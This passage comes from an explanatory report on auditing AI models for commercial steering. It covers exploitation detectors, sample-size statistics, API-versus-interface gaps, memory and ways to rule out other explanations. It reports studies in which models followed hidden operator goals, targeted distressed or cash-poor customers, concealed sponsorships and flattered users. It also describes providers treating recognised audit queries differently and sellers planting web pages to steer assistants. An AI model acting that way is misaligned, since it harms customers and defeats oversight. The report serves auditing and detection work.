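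The table gives the share of replies that pushed the goal option. The customer could not see the goal in any version, and in the last column's version the assistant also had to avoid revealing it.

| Model | No goal | Stated goal | Concealed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open-source models | 13.9% | 54.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 16.1% | 91.4% | 58.2% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 7.9% | 88.0% | 49.4% |
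| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.2% | 66.9% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.0% | 31.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.4% |

Fourteen of the 15 models followed the goal. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, hardly followed it in any version, so a model can resist such instructions. Newer models are not always better at this, since Gemini-3.6-Flash, the newest Gemini model in the test, followed the goal.

Jiang and colleagues used a difference-in-differences, with the matched messages as the comparison group, to measure whether the models targeted customers' weaknesses. In the open-source models, a stated goal raised exploitation by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for customers with plenty, and by 6.7 points more for distressed customers than for calm ones. It did not raise exploitation more for customers who lacked knowledge or had nobody to talk to. Twelve of the 15 models targeted distress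 or lack of money. GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse with money, and in one reply advised a customer who was short of it not to pay for the seat selection that the operator wanted to sell.

The researchers then trained small language models to separate exploitative replies from ordinary sales talk, using only the open-source models' replies to a stated goal. On new decisions, and on models outside the training data, the best detector was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% of the time when it also had the customer's message. Untrained AI judges averaged at most 62% (guessing would give 50%). The same sentence can be exploitative or harmless depending on what the customer said, so an auditor should ask for both sides of the conversation.

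Jiang and colleagues found that the AUROC for detecting exploitation stayed at 89% to 90% when the goal was concealed, where chance is 50%. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. They used it because it measures detection without requiring a cut-off.

Attributing a push to the operator was much harder, because models sometimes push an option on their own and the detector had to tell those replies from ones caused by an operator's goal. It scored about 94% when the goal was stated, but when the goal was concealed it scored 61% on the open-source models and 53% on the others. On 50 replies from the concealed-goal test, the two annotators did little better, with 56% and 66% correct. Adding examples with concealed goals to the training data raised the detector's score on the unfamiliar models from 53%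 to 84%, but an auditor may not know which forms of concealment to include. Conversation records can therefore show that an assistant exploits customers without showing that the operator wanted it to. Finding the cause requires the comparisons described in earlier sections.

Most of this detector's flags would also be wrong if exploitative replies were rare. In a test where 9.1% of replies were exploitative, a version given both sides of the conversation caught 67% of them, and 65% of its flags were correct. These figures imply a specificity of about 96.4%. At a prevalence of 1%, only about 16% of its flags would be correct, close to the 14% in the bank example.

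The detector also missed exploitation more often among the customers most exposed to it. For the GPT and Gemini models, it missed 30.4% of exploitative pushes aimed at customers short of money and 3.3% of those aimed at customers with plenty of money. If 10% of the pushes in each group were exploitative and there were no false alarms, it would flag 7.0% of pushes in the poorer group and 9.7% in the richer one. An auditor who compared these raw rates would wrongly conclude that poorer customers were exploited less often. Edwards and colleagues advise using separate error rates for each group in such cases.

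The push rates aren't estimates of what happens on real websites, because every goal opposed the model's own preference, every conversation had one message and one reply, and the scenarios were invented. AUROC also fell from 84% to 73% when a detector was tested on a kind of weakness missing from its training data. In real records, customers will disclose many things that no researcher thought to include.

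### Developers' analyses of real conversations

Developers already analyze real conversations automatically. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this. A model first extracts features from each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. The system then groups conversations with similar features, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information. Analysts see the summaries without reading the conversations.

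Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations to the right topic category. Sorting by topic is easier than recognising exploitation, so this result is weak evidence of how well such a system would detect steering. Clio's privacy protection has no formal guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from the summaries.

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to study what people ask Claude for, how this differs between languages, and how some users misuse the service. For example, they found a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines. These results describe users' behaviour and do not measure commercial steering by the assistant. The published analysis also excludes business customers and API users, so it would normally leave out an assistant that a bank or travel agency builds on Claude.

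A later study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used the same tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that an exchange could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Among severe cases, the potential to distort beliefs was the most common, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At such a low rate, a classifier needs extremely high specificity, because even one with 99.9% specificity would flag about one in every 1,000 harmless conversations.

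Among conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the models caused the rise, and note that different people may have been giving ratings. The new models' style could also have changed the classifier's error rates. Users gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, further evidence that approval is a poor measure of good advice.

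None of the three forms of harm is commercial steering, although steering could contribute to any of them. Claude also carries no advertising, so its consumer conversations are unlikely to show the effects of advertisers' money. A developer that sells advertising could adapt the method by having the model record whether each reply pushed a product that the user's request gave no reason to prefer, then comparing tiers with and without advertisements. If the bank classifier's error rates applied to both tiers, flagged rates of 6.5% and 5.75% would mean that the true steering rates differed by 1 percentage point. The developer would need to validate the classifier separately in each tier and compare similar requests, because paying users may ask for different things. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so most of the expense would be paying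 people to label the validation samples.

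## Which replies to sample, and how many

A developer can analyse its own conversation records, but an outside auditor usually has to generate replies by sending questions to the assistant. The auditor chooses which questions to send, whether to use the consumer app or the API, whose account to use and how many times to repeat each question. These choices determine which users the results describe and how small a distortion the audit can detect.

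### An audit of shopping advice

For their September 2026 audit, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wanted questions from real users, so they searched two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-1M. A language model flagged 3,432 possible requests for commercial advice. The researchers used 593 of these to develop their labelling rules, read the other 2,839 and confirmed 2,528 of them as genuine requests.

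The researchers selected 117 general questions about physical products from this collection, leaving out very specific requests and any that mentioned a place. Half the questions had eight words or fewer. Each question was sent with its original spelling, three times under each of five conditions: ChatGPT's consumer interface (the website the public uses), ChatGPT's API, Gemini's consumer interface, Gemini's API, and Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI Overview. Of the 1,755 attempts, 1,536 produced a response. Nearly all the failures were searches without a usable AI Overview.

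| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that call a product "best" | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Recommendations that ask the user a question | 82% | 94% | 97% |
| Overlap of products between repetitions | 17.8% | 28.7% | 42.1% |
| Overlap of cited websites between repetitions | 26.0% | 29.8% | 45.9% |
| Overlap of cited websites between interface and API | 12.0% | 14.8% | – |

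Overlap is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two. Two lists of five products overlap by 43% (3/7) if they share three products and by 11% (1/9) if they share one. ChatGPT's product lists differed between repetitions about as much as they differed from those in AI Overviews. The true overlaps are somewhat higher than the table shows, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

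Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports similar instability. The marketing research firm SparkToro and a start-up that tracks brands in AI replies had hundreds of volunteers run 2,961 prompts, and put the chance of getting the same list of brands twice from ChatGPT or Google at less than one in 100. According to Search Engine Land, they concluded that a brand's position in a single list means very little, but that the share of replies naming it, over many prompts and runs, may still be informative. An auditor should therefore measure recommendation shares instead of comparing individual lists.

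The shopping audit has several limits. It used logged-out sessions, which have no memory of the user and may also miss any effect of advertising, since OpenAI's first advertising test covered only logged-in adults. All the requests came from the Netherlands, though most of the questions were in English. The people who wrote the questions were unusually interested in technology, and three repetitions cannot capture everything a service might recommend. The audit covered general questions about physical products, so its results might not hold for pensions or bank accounts.

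An auditor can also have a model write the questions. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) defined nine kinds of consumer, such as budget-conscious or health-conscious, and used GPT-4o to write more than 2,000 questions for them across ten topics, including one about which airline alliances offer the most comprehensive benefits. This method can cover any product and any kind of customer, including customers who rarely appear in public collections. But a model may write longer and tidier questions than people do, and these differences could affect the result, given the earlier finding that budgets and needs change which brands a model names. An auditor can check for this by sending a sample of real questions on the same topics and comparing the recommendation shares.

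### The API and the consumer interface

An API is much easier to audit than a website because the auditor can choose the model, fix its settings and send thousands of requests automatically. However, the low overlap between website and API results suggests that API results may not match what consumers see.

Random variation accounts for much of that low overlap. When the researchers repeated a question on ChatGPT's own website, the two sets of cited sources overlapped by only 26.0%, compared with 12.0% between the website and the API. For Gemini, the corresponding figures are 29.8% and 14.8%. The overlap with the API is still only about half of what repetition alone would produce. Timing is unlikely to explain this difference, because the researchers sent each question to the API within 0.3 seconds of capturing the website's reply.

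Gemini's API was 44.4 percentage points more likely than its consumer interface to cite YouTube, which Google owns, and 29.1 points more likely to cite Reddit, which has a data agreement with Google. An auditor who used the API to investigate whether Gemini favours Google's sites or those of its partners would have greatly overestimated how often consumers see those sites cited.

These comparisons cover cited websites, not the products that the interfaces and APIs recommended, which may have been more alike. The researchers also could not confirm that the interface and the API ran the same model. ChatGPT's logged-out page did not identify its model, so they relied on the model name ChatGPT gave when asked.

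In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the consumer interface. They used identical questions with known scoring rules and switched memory off. All seven versions scored higher through the API, by an average of 3.4 points.

One of the tests measures flattery by counting how often the model sides with the writer in both a personal dispute and a version with the moral roles reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this far more often in the consumer interface, where its score was 28.4 points worse than through the API. An auditor who tested only the API would have badly underestimated the flattery that users encountered.

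The researchers tried to make the API imitate the website by adding system prompts that people had published as copies of the real ones, but the average size of the gap in scores only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which concerns health advice, notes that consumer chatbots have undocumented settings and health features that an API user cannot fully reproduce.

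The API is still useful for experiments that need a controlled incentive, and for finding products or questions that deserve a closer look. To make claims about consumers, the auditor should then repeat the key comparisons through the consumer interface. Both halves of each comparison should run at the same time because, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes, many updates are unannounced.

### Calculating the sample size

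Suppose an auditor suspects that a fee has raised Northgate's recommendation share from 20% to 22%. Before collecting any replies, the auditor should calculate how many it would take to detect that rise. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. For two separate groups of independent replies, the approximate number needed in each group is

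n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% power. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the same kind of approximation. For a rise from 20% to 22%, the calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1716) / 0.02² ≈ 6,500

Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take only about 1,100 replies per group. The required number is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so halving the difference that the auditor wants to detect roughly quadruples it.

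If the claim concerns one exact question, sending it 6,500 times in new conversations gives 6,500 independent replies. But auditors usually want to make a claim about all the questions customers ask about bank accounts. For that claim, ten replies to the same question contain less information than one reply to each of ten different questions, because the repeated question may itself favour Northgate and affect all ten replies.

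The intra-query correlation, ρ (rho), measures how strongly the wording of a question determines the answer. It is zero if Northgate is equally likely to appear in reply to every question, and 1 if each question always gets the same answer. The statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, gives the factor by which repetition increases the required sample:

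design effect = 1 + ρ × (repetitions per query − 1)

If each question is sent ten times and replies to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the auditor needs 1 + 0.5 × 9, or 5.5, times as many replies. That is 6,500 × 5.5, or about 36,000 per group, from about 3,600 questions. Sending 6,500 questions once each would give the same precision with less than a fifth of the replies.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains this by splitting the uncertainty into two parts:

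variance of the average = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / number of questions

Repeating questions reduces only the variance within each question, while adding questions also reduces the variance between them. Miller gives an example in which the probability of a particular answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking every question twice reduces the total variance by a third, whereas asking twice as many questions once each reduces it by half, for the same number of replies. In this example, even unlimited repetition could not reduce the variance by more than two-thirds.

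Ignoring this clustering can make an audit look much more precise than it is. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. If an auditor used a different set of 117 questions in each of two groups and sent each question three times, with a correlation of 0.5 between replies to the same question, the 351 replies per group would give only about as much information as 175 independent ones. That would be enough to detect a rise from 20% to about 33%, but not a rise of 2 or 5 points.

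Different wordings of the same question should not be counted as separate questions either. In Vikati and Ong's *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing*, the company Amplifying sent 132 product queries three times each to ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, for 792 conversations. But the 132 queries were four wordings for each of 33 product categories, so "best laptop under 1000" and "top laptop below $1000" counted as two queries. An auditor should treat the category as the unit of analysis. GYROval cites about 50 groups as a usual minimum, because standard methods tend to underestimate the margin of error with fewer.

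In paired tests, the differences between questions largely cancel out. If the fee has the same effect on every question and ρ is 0.5, the auditor needs only about 3,250 replies from each version, whether from 3,250 questions sent once each or 325 sent ten times each. Using more questions is still safer, because if the fee affects only questions about travel, a sample of 325 might contain very few of them.

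Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature (a setting that controls how randomly it picks words) to eliminate random variation, because this changes the behaviour under study. Suppose an assistant names a rival bank in 40% of replies, and a fee raises Northgate's share from 30% to 35%. At a temperature of zero, the assistant might name the rival every time, with or without the fee, and the auditor would not detect the 5-point distortion.

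### Personalisation and memory

Many assistants store earlier conversations or facts about the user, so two people who send the same question can receive different advice, and both replies can differ from what a new account would receive.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, compared replies in real accounts with replies from the API. They had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and copy the replies into a survey, then sent the same prompts to the same models through the APIs. When the prompt asked for five companies, Tesla was recommended in 93% of API replies but only 35% of replies in real accounts. These were older models, and the interface as well as personalisation may have contributed to the difference.

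A gap that large could hide a distortion. An incentive to recommend Tesla could add at most 7 percentage points to a share of 93%, but far more to a share of 35%. An auditor who tested only the API might find almost no effect while real users saw many more recommendations for the sponsor.

Memory can also change what a reply leaves out, which for the bank assistant could be the overdraft charges. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that with a long stored memory, Gemini left out facts that matter to a decision 40% of the time, up from 16%. Adding one line about the user, such as a low income or dyslexia, raised the rate by at most 8 points in any model. A test account with a one-line profile would therefore miss most of the effect of a long history.

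A user's stated identity can have a larger effect on which brands appear. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026), Jack, Lehman and colleagues, who work at a marketing firm, sent questions such as "best CRM software" with an opening line that described the buyer. They ran 2,000 tests with ten kinds of buyer. Brand lists overlapped by 42% to 51% when the buyer was the same and by 22% to 35% when the buyer was different. Market leaders mostly kept their places, but up to 75% of mid-sized brands changed with the buyer, although this figure includes ordinary variation between runs.

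Such a change may be good advice, so for each kind of buyer, an auditor should compare replies with and without the incentive.

### Simulated accounts and volunteers

An auditor can simulate users by creating accounts with chosen histories, or study real users who volunteer their records. With simulated accounts, the auditor can run experiments, such as creating two accounts that differ only in apparent income or choosing at random which accounts carry advertising. But the results apply to real users only if the simulated histories resemble theirs.

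Wang, Ho and Koyejo tested this by giving models three kinds of simulated background. Past conversations, whether random or relevant to the question, produced less varied recommendations than real accounts received, while a written profile of the user tended to produce more varied ones. None of the methods reliably matched real accounts, so the researchers suggest calibrating the simulations with data from real users.

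Data donation collects conversations that people have already had, so the auditor doesn't have to invent questions, histories or follow-ups. But volunteers may differ from other users, and before sharing their records they may remove conversations about debt or illness, where steering could do the most harm. Donated records also lack a baseline.

Conversations from the same person are not independent. If 500 volunteers each donate 20 shopping conversations and the correlation within a person is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 19, or 2.9. The 10,000 conversations then provide about as much information as 3,400 independent ones. Recruiting more people would generally help more than collecting more conversations from each person.

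Auditors can ask volunteers to send fixed questions from their own accounts, as Wang, Ho and Koyejo did. This is a useful compromise because the auditor controls the questions while the volunteers' real memory and settings stay in place. The volunteers should include people on the plans that carry the incentive. A panel of ChatGPT Plus subscribers, for example, would reveal little about advertising that appears only on the Free and Go plans.

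### Small groups and many brands

A distortion that affects only a small fraction of customers takes far more replies to detect in the overall average than among those customers alone. Suppose a fee raises Northgate's share from 20% to 40% among the 5% of customers who have recently lost a job, and has no effect on anyone else. The overall share rises only to 21%. Detecting that 1-point rise would take about 25,600 independent replies per group. An auditor who sampled only replies to customers who had recently lost a job would need about 80 per group.

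The auditor needs to decide in advance which groups might be profitable or easy to influence, and sample each one heavily. The auditor can then weight each group by its true size to estimate the average effect on all customers. However, nobody can anticipate every relevant group, and searching through hundreds of them after collecting the data will produce some striking results by chance.

If an auditor tests 2,000 brands at the 5% level and the assistant favours none of them, about 100 will still appear to have gained or lost recommendations. If the assistant does favour 20 of the brands, and the audit has 80% power for each, it will correctly flag about 16 of them. It will also wrongly flag about 99 of the other 1,980, so only about 14% of the flags will be right.

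The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 2,000 brands, a result would need a p-value below 0.000025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 21,000 independent replies per group instead of 6,500.

If some false alarms are acceptable, the auditor can control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flags that are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg method does this in three steps:

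1. Sort the brands by p-value, starting with the smallest.
2. Find the last brand for which p ≤ 0.05 × rank / number of brands.
3. Flag that brand and every brand above it.

If the 20th brand out of 2,000 has a p-value of 0.0004, it passes, because its threshold is 0.05 × 20/2,000, or 0.0005. If no later brand passes, the auditor flags 20 brands and should expect about one false alarm among them. That guarantee assumes independent tests or certain kinds of positive correlation. Brands that compete for places in the same reply do not fully meet this condition, so the result is approximate. Wang, Baumann and colleagues applied the method to their 63 comparisons of individual systems and tests.

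An auditor who knows which brands pay the operator can avoid most of the problem by running a single test that compares all of them, as one group, with similar brands that do not pay. If the auditor doesn't know which brands pay, they can use one batch of replies to find suspicious brands and a new batch to test only those. The second batch also gives a fairer estimate of the size of the effect, because brands that stand out in a large search usually do so partly by chance.

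### When a provider can recognise a test

Automated tests can look different from ordinary use, and a provider that recognises them may treat them differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) discusses this risk for companies that sell access to a model and might secretly substitute a cheaper version. Such a company could use the promised model for queries it recognised as an auditor's and the cheaper one for everyone else's. An assistant's operator could similarly keep the incentive from affecting its replies to a suspected auditor, and the audit would then find no distortion however many replies it collected.

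The main check is to compare the test results with real users' records. Suppose a partner brand appears in 20% of replies to test accounts and 26% of the replies that volunteers received to similar questions. With the equivalent of 1,000 independent replies on each side, the difference is 6 points plus or minus 3.7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Special treatment of the test accounts is only one possible reason for the gap. The volunteers may have asked slightly different questions, used a different plan or had histories that made the brand more suitable. To narrow these down, the auditor can ask volunteers to send the test questions from their own accounts during the same week. The auditor can also send the volunteers' original questions from test accounts on the same plan. If a gap remains with the same questions, plan and dates, the auditor should ask the volunteers to repeat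 the test with memory switched off. If the gap still persists, that would be a good reason to seek the provider's records of how it handled both sets of requests.

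## Ruling out other explanations

An auditor who finds that an assistant recommends Northgate more often than similar banks cannot yet conclude that the fee is the cause. There are other possible explanations, and they predict different patterns. Northgate may be a better bank, or just a better-known one. Outside sellers may have published a lot of praise for it online, a content licence may have changed what the assistant reads, or Northgate may happen to suit the customers who ask.

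| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Northgate is better | Assistants that earn no fee recommend it too, and customers who choose it do well |
| It is famous in the training text | The assistant favours the name even without web search, whatever the customer needs |
| Outside sellers planted web pages | Replies repeat claims from a group of similar pages |
| A content licence changed the sources | Every bank that the licensed publisher praises gains, including those that pay nothing |
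| Different customers are asking | The gap disappears when everyone asks the same questions |
| The fee caused it | Northgate's share follows the fee as it starts, changes and ends |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. If Northgate's fame accounts for 4 of its 5 extra points, the fee may still account for the other one.

### Fame in the training text

Fame is hard to separate from merit because good products tend to become famous. Rienecker and colleagues used their question-writing method, ChoiceEval, to measure how strongly models favour particular names. In March 2025 they asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 2,070 questions on ten topics, each in a new conversation, and recorded the top five recommendations in every reply.

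Tesla appeared in 92% of GPT-4o's replies about electric cars, 91% of Gemini's and 89% of DeepSeek's, although the Chinese company BYD sells more of them. Across the ten topics, the option each model named most often appeared in 70% to 76% of its replies on average. A payment from Tesla is a poor explanation because it would have had to influence three competing developers, one of them Chinese, by almost the same amount, whereas Tesla's fame would affect all three models.

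GPT-4o and Gemini also favoured American options. The ten cities Gemini recommended most often for a weekend away were all in the United States, as were nine of GPT-4o's top ten, even though the researchers asked from Sweden. DeepSeek leaned towards European cities. Rienecker and colleagues think the main cause is the large amount of American, English-language material in training text, but they did not test this. Their measure also counts a model as neutral only if it recommends each region equally often, which can exaggerate the bias. By that measure, Gemini recommended American laptops about 80 times as often as European ones, but Europe has few large laptop makers.

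An auditor can test whether the assistant favours Northgate's account because the company is well known by describing the account under an invented name, with the same charges and terms. If the assistant stops favouring it, the name mattered. Fame still might not be the reason, because a developer could have trained the assistant to favour that name for money.

### Pages planted by outside sellers

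Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, traced a commercial operation in China that publishes articles for AI assistants to find. They ordered two articles about an invented company from a vendor and noted which accounts published them. Searching for the other clients those accounts promoted led them to more accounts, and they kept the ones that posted in a coordinated way, for example by sharing titles. This gave them 3,755 accounts on three platforms. The 1,985 they analysed had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. On Bilibili, the main platform in the study, the median account had nine followers, so the operation evidently did not depend on them.

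The researchers next asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Baidu's Wenxin, for recommendations in categories that the network promoted. They attributed 4.5% of the cited pages to the network when they counted only pages by accounts they had identified, and 20% when they counted every page that names the client, which includes genuine coverage. Asked about road bikes, Wenxin described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" in two of three runs. The phrase appears in the titles of 254 articles on Bilibili, and the "king" is one of the network's clients. A slogan like this is useful evidence of outside influence, because paying the assistant's operator would not put the slogan into a reply.

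None of this shows how many recommendations the articles caused. The assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited at least one page naming it and in 15% of other answers, but some clients also have independent coverage. In a separate set of 334 answers, the assistants named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brand in each category 68% of the time. The leading brands are a poor baseline because assistants would probably name them anyway. Brands that are similar in size to the clients but bought no articles would be a better baseline.

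Controlled tests show that outside text can strongly affect recommendations. *Incumbent Advantage*, cited earlier, also found that invented claims of clinical evidence reliably beat the established brand in direct comparisons. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes an experiment by Nestaas and colleagues in which manipulated pages raised recommendations of a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%, an increase five times the shift that an auditor might suspect for Northgate.

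According to *Into ChatGPT's Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work*, a marketer named Deana Burke bought a web address for $11.25 and built a three-page site for an invented deodorant. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) says that ChatGPT and other models began recommending it three weeks later. Because the deodorant did not exist, neither quality nor fame can explain the recommendations.

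An operator can check this explanation by removing the suspicious pages from the search results and repeating the requests. If Northgate's share falls from 35% to 30%, the pages account for its 5 extra points. Switching off web search would be a cruder test, because it would also remove any effect of the fee on which pages the assistant reads. The auditor should identify suspicious pages by how their publishers behave as well as by their style, because publishers can change their style. After a Chinese television exposé in March 2026, the network that Tang and colleagues describe used fewer "top ten" titles and more titles phrased as buyers' questions.

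### Licences and customers

If the assistant's developer licenses a personal-finance magazine that has always praised Northgate, Northgate's share of recommendations could rise on the day the licence starts, even if Northgate pays nothing. If the magazine also praises Eastvale Bank, the licence should raise Eastvale's share too, so a rise for Northgate alone would make the licence a weaker explanation. But the incentive may also explain the licence. A developer that chose the magazine because its recommendations suited advertisers would be distorting advice through the licence.

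Differences between customers can create a gap without any change in the advice. Suppose two apps use the same assistant, and only one earns a fee from Northgate. Both recommend Northgate to 40% of people opening their first account and to 20% of everyone else. If first-time customers make up 75% of the users of the app with the fee and 25% of the users of the other, the shares are

0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 20% = 35%

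0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20% = 25%

The 10-point gap comes entirely from differences between the two apps' customers. Sending the same questions to both apps removes the gap, provided neither app uses stored information about its customers.

### Tests of the fee explanation

A negative control is something the incentive should not affect. If Northgate pays a fee on current accounts but not on mortgages, the fee should raise recommendations of its current accounts but not of its mortgages. If both rise by 5 points, something that helps the whole bank, such as an advertising campaign, is a more likely cause than the fee. This control would not rule out a campaign for current accounts only. It could also hide a real distortion, because a model that has learned to favour Northgate may recommend its mortgages more often too. Banks that pay no fee can also serve as controls, although they may lose recommendations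 to Northgate.

The control must not itself change the model's behavior, which is easy to get wrong with language models. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested whether an inducement made AI agents yield to pressure over a financial audit, and compared it with a filler message of similar length and form. One filler message, a statement that a partner had reviewed the file and found the papers in order, by itself made the agents less likely to yield.

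If the fee is the cause, a larger fee should usually produce a larger shift, a pattern called dose-response. An auditor might find that fees of £20, £40 and £60 go with gains of 2, 4 and 6 points. Bank size could still explain that pattern if larger banks pay higher fees and also attract more recommendations. Varying the fee at random in a test copy rules out this explanation, but a higher fee could also suggest to the model that the account is more expensive or exclusive. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites simulations in which changing a price in a prompt also altered what the model assumed about characteristics the prompt did not mention. The prompt should therefore state the account's charges and terms in full.

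Advice can be biased even if it changes little with the size of the incentive. In the flight experiments, some models often recommended the sponsor, but the size of the commission made little difference to how often they did so. Tang and colleagues found no relation between how many articles a client published and how often assistants named it, but they compared only 14 clients, all of them heavy publishers. In a sample that small, a correlation must be at least about 0.54 to be distinguishable from chance. A separate test of 40 clients at four levels of publishing also found no relation, so low statistical power probably doesn't fully explain the result.

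The effects of incentives can also overlap. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested a shopping agent that made the best purchase in all 60 runs without steering. Its success rate fell by 36.7 points with sponsored placement alone and by 25 points with preferential ranking alone. With these and six other methods together, it fell by 48.3 points, less than the sum of the first two drops. An auditor who expects each incentive to add its full effect might wrongly conclude that a second one had none.

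A reversal when the fee ends is usually better evidence than a single change, but Northgate might stop advertising on the day it stops paying, which could also lower its share of recommendations. The share may also stay high after a real distortion ends, if the extra recommendations led to more reviews of Northgate that the assistant now reads.

Comparing the assistant with a rival that earns no fee can help rule out fame and merit as explanations, since these should benefit Northgate in both. But assistants differ for many reasons. In the ChoiceEval audit, Marriott appeared in 77% of GPT-4o's replies about hotel chains but only 42.5% of DeepSeek's, and the study gives no evidence that payments caused the gap. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test by Podqi in which risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers,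 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. None of the three companies has an obvious reason to promote fake shops. Agreement between two assistants isn't conclusive either, since both may earn fees from Northgate or read the same planted pages.

When the auditor cannot rule out a hidden confounder, sensitivity analysis gives the strength it would need to explain the result. One measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017:

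E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

R is the ratio of the two shares. If fee-paying accounts average 30% and others 20%, R is 1.5 and E is about 2.4. A hidden attribute could explain the whole difference if it were 2.4 times as common among fee-payers and multiplied an account's share by 2.4. If either factor were smaller, the other would have to be larger.

Local branches could be such an attribute. Suppose every fee-paying account has branches, a third of the others do, and branches double an account's share from 15% to 30%. Fee-paying accounts would then average 30% and the others 20%, even if the fee had no effect. The auditor should also calculate E for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. If that end is 1.1, E is only about 1.4, and a much weaker attribute could make the result compatible with no effect.

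Comparing the E-value with the effects of measured attributes helps the auditor judge whether an unmeasured attribute could plausibly explain the pattern. If price has the largest measured effect and changes shares by a factor of only 1.3, an unknown attribute with a factor of 2.4 is less plausible.

### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far a finding should change the auditor's mind:

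new odds = old odds × P(pattern if distorted) / P(pattern if not distorted)

Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% probability that a fee distorts the assistant's advice, or odds of 10 to 90. The auditor then finds a pattern that is five times as likely with distortion as without it. The odds become 50 to 90, which is a probability of 50/140, or about 36%.

The factor of five has to take account of every rival explanation. A high recommendation share by itself might occur in 60% of distorted cases and 50% of undistorted ones, because famous products also have high shares. That ratio of 1.2 would raise the probability of distortion only from 10% to 12%. A rise on the day the fee starts, with no rise in mortgages for which no fee is paid, is much stronger evidence.

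A second, independent finding of the same strength multiplies the odds by five again, bringing them to 250 to 90, a probability of about 74%. If the prior were 1%, the same two findings would raise it to only 20%.

A second test adds less evidence if it shares the first test's flaws. Suppose 100 of 1,000 assistants are distorted, and a test flags half of the distorted ones and a tenth of the others. It flags 50 distorted assistants and 90 undistorted ones, so 36% of those it flags are distorted. A second test with the same error rates but independent errors will flag 25 of the 50 and nine of the 90, so 74% of the assistants flagged by both tests are distorted. If both tests use the same AI judge, which makes the same mistakes each time, the second test flags the same 140 assistants and the share stays at 36%. If the tests share only part of the flaw, and the second flags 25 of the 50 and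 30 of the 90, the share rises to 45%.

A flaw shared across tests can cause a large error. In an early version of *Just Ask for a Table*, the judge could read the models' private reasoning, where the phrase "Sponsoring Partners" appeared, so it counted the sponsorship as disclosed even when the reply to the user did not mention it. The measured concealment rate was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original experiment. Testing more models with that judge would have produced the same error.

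The best second test is one that could be wrong for different reasons from the first. For example, a paired test could be wrong because the test copy differs from the live service. An outcome test on real customers does not have that weakness, though it has others. Two regressions that both leave out local branches provide little more evidence than one, even if they use different replies.

### Tilt, cause and intent

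An auditor may want to conclude that the advice is biased, that an incentive caused the bias, or that someone intended it. Each conclusion needs more evidence than the one before.

Tang and colleagues found that Wenxin drew 27% of its citations in one set of questions, and 41% in another, from Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu owns. In the first set, no other assistant drew as much as 1% from there. This is good evidence that Wenxin's sources lean towards Baidu, but it doesn't show that Baidu's income is the reason. Baidu's search engine may index its own platform more completely than it indexes others.

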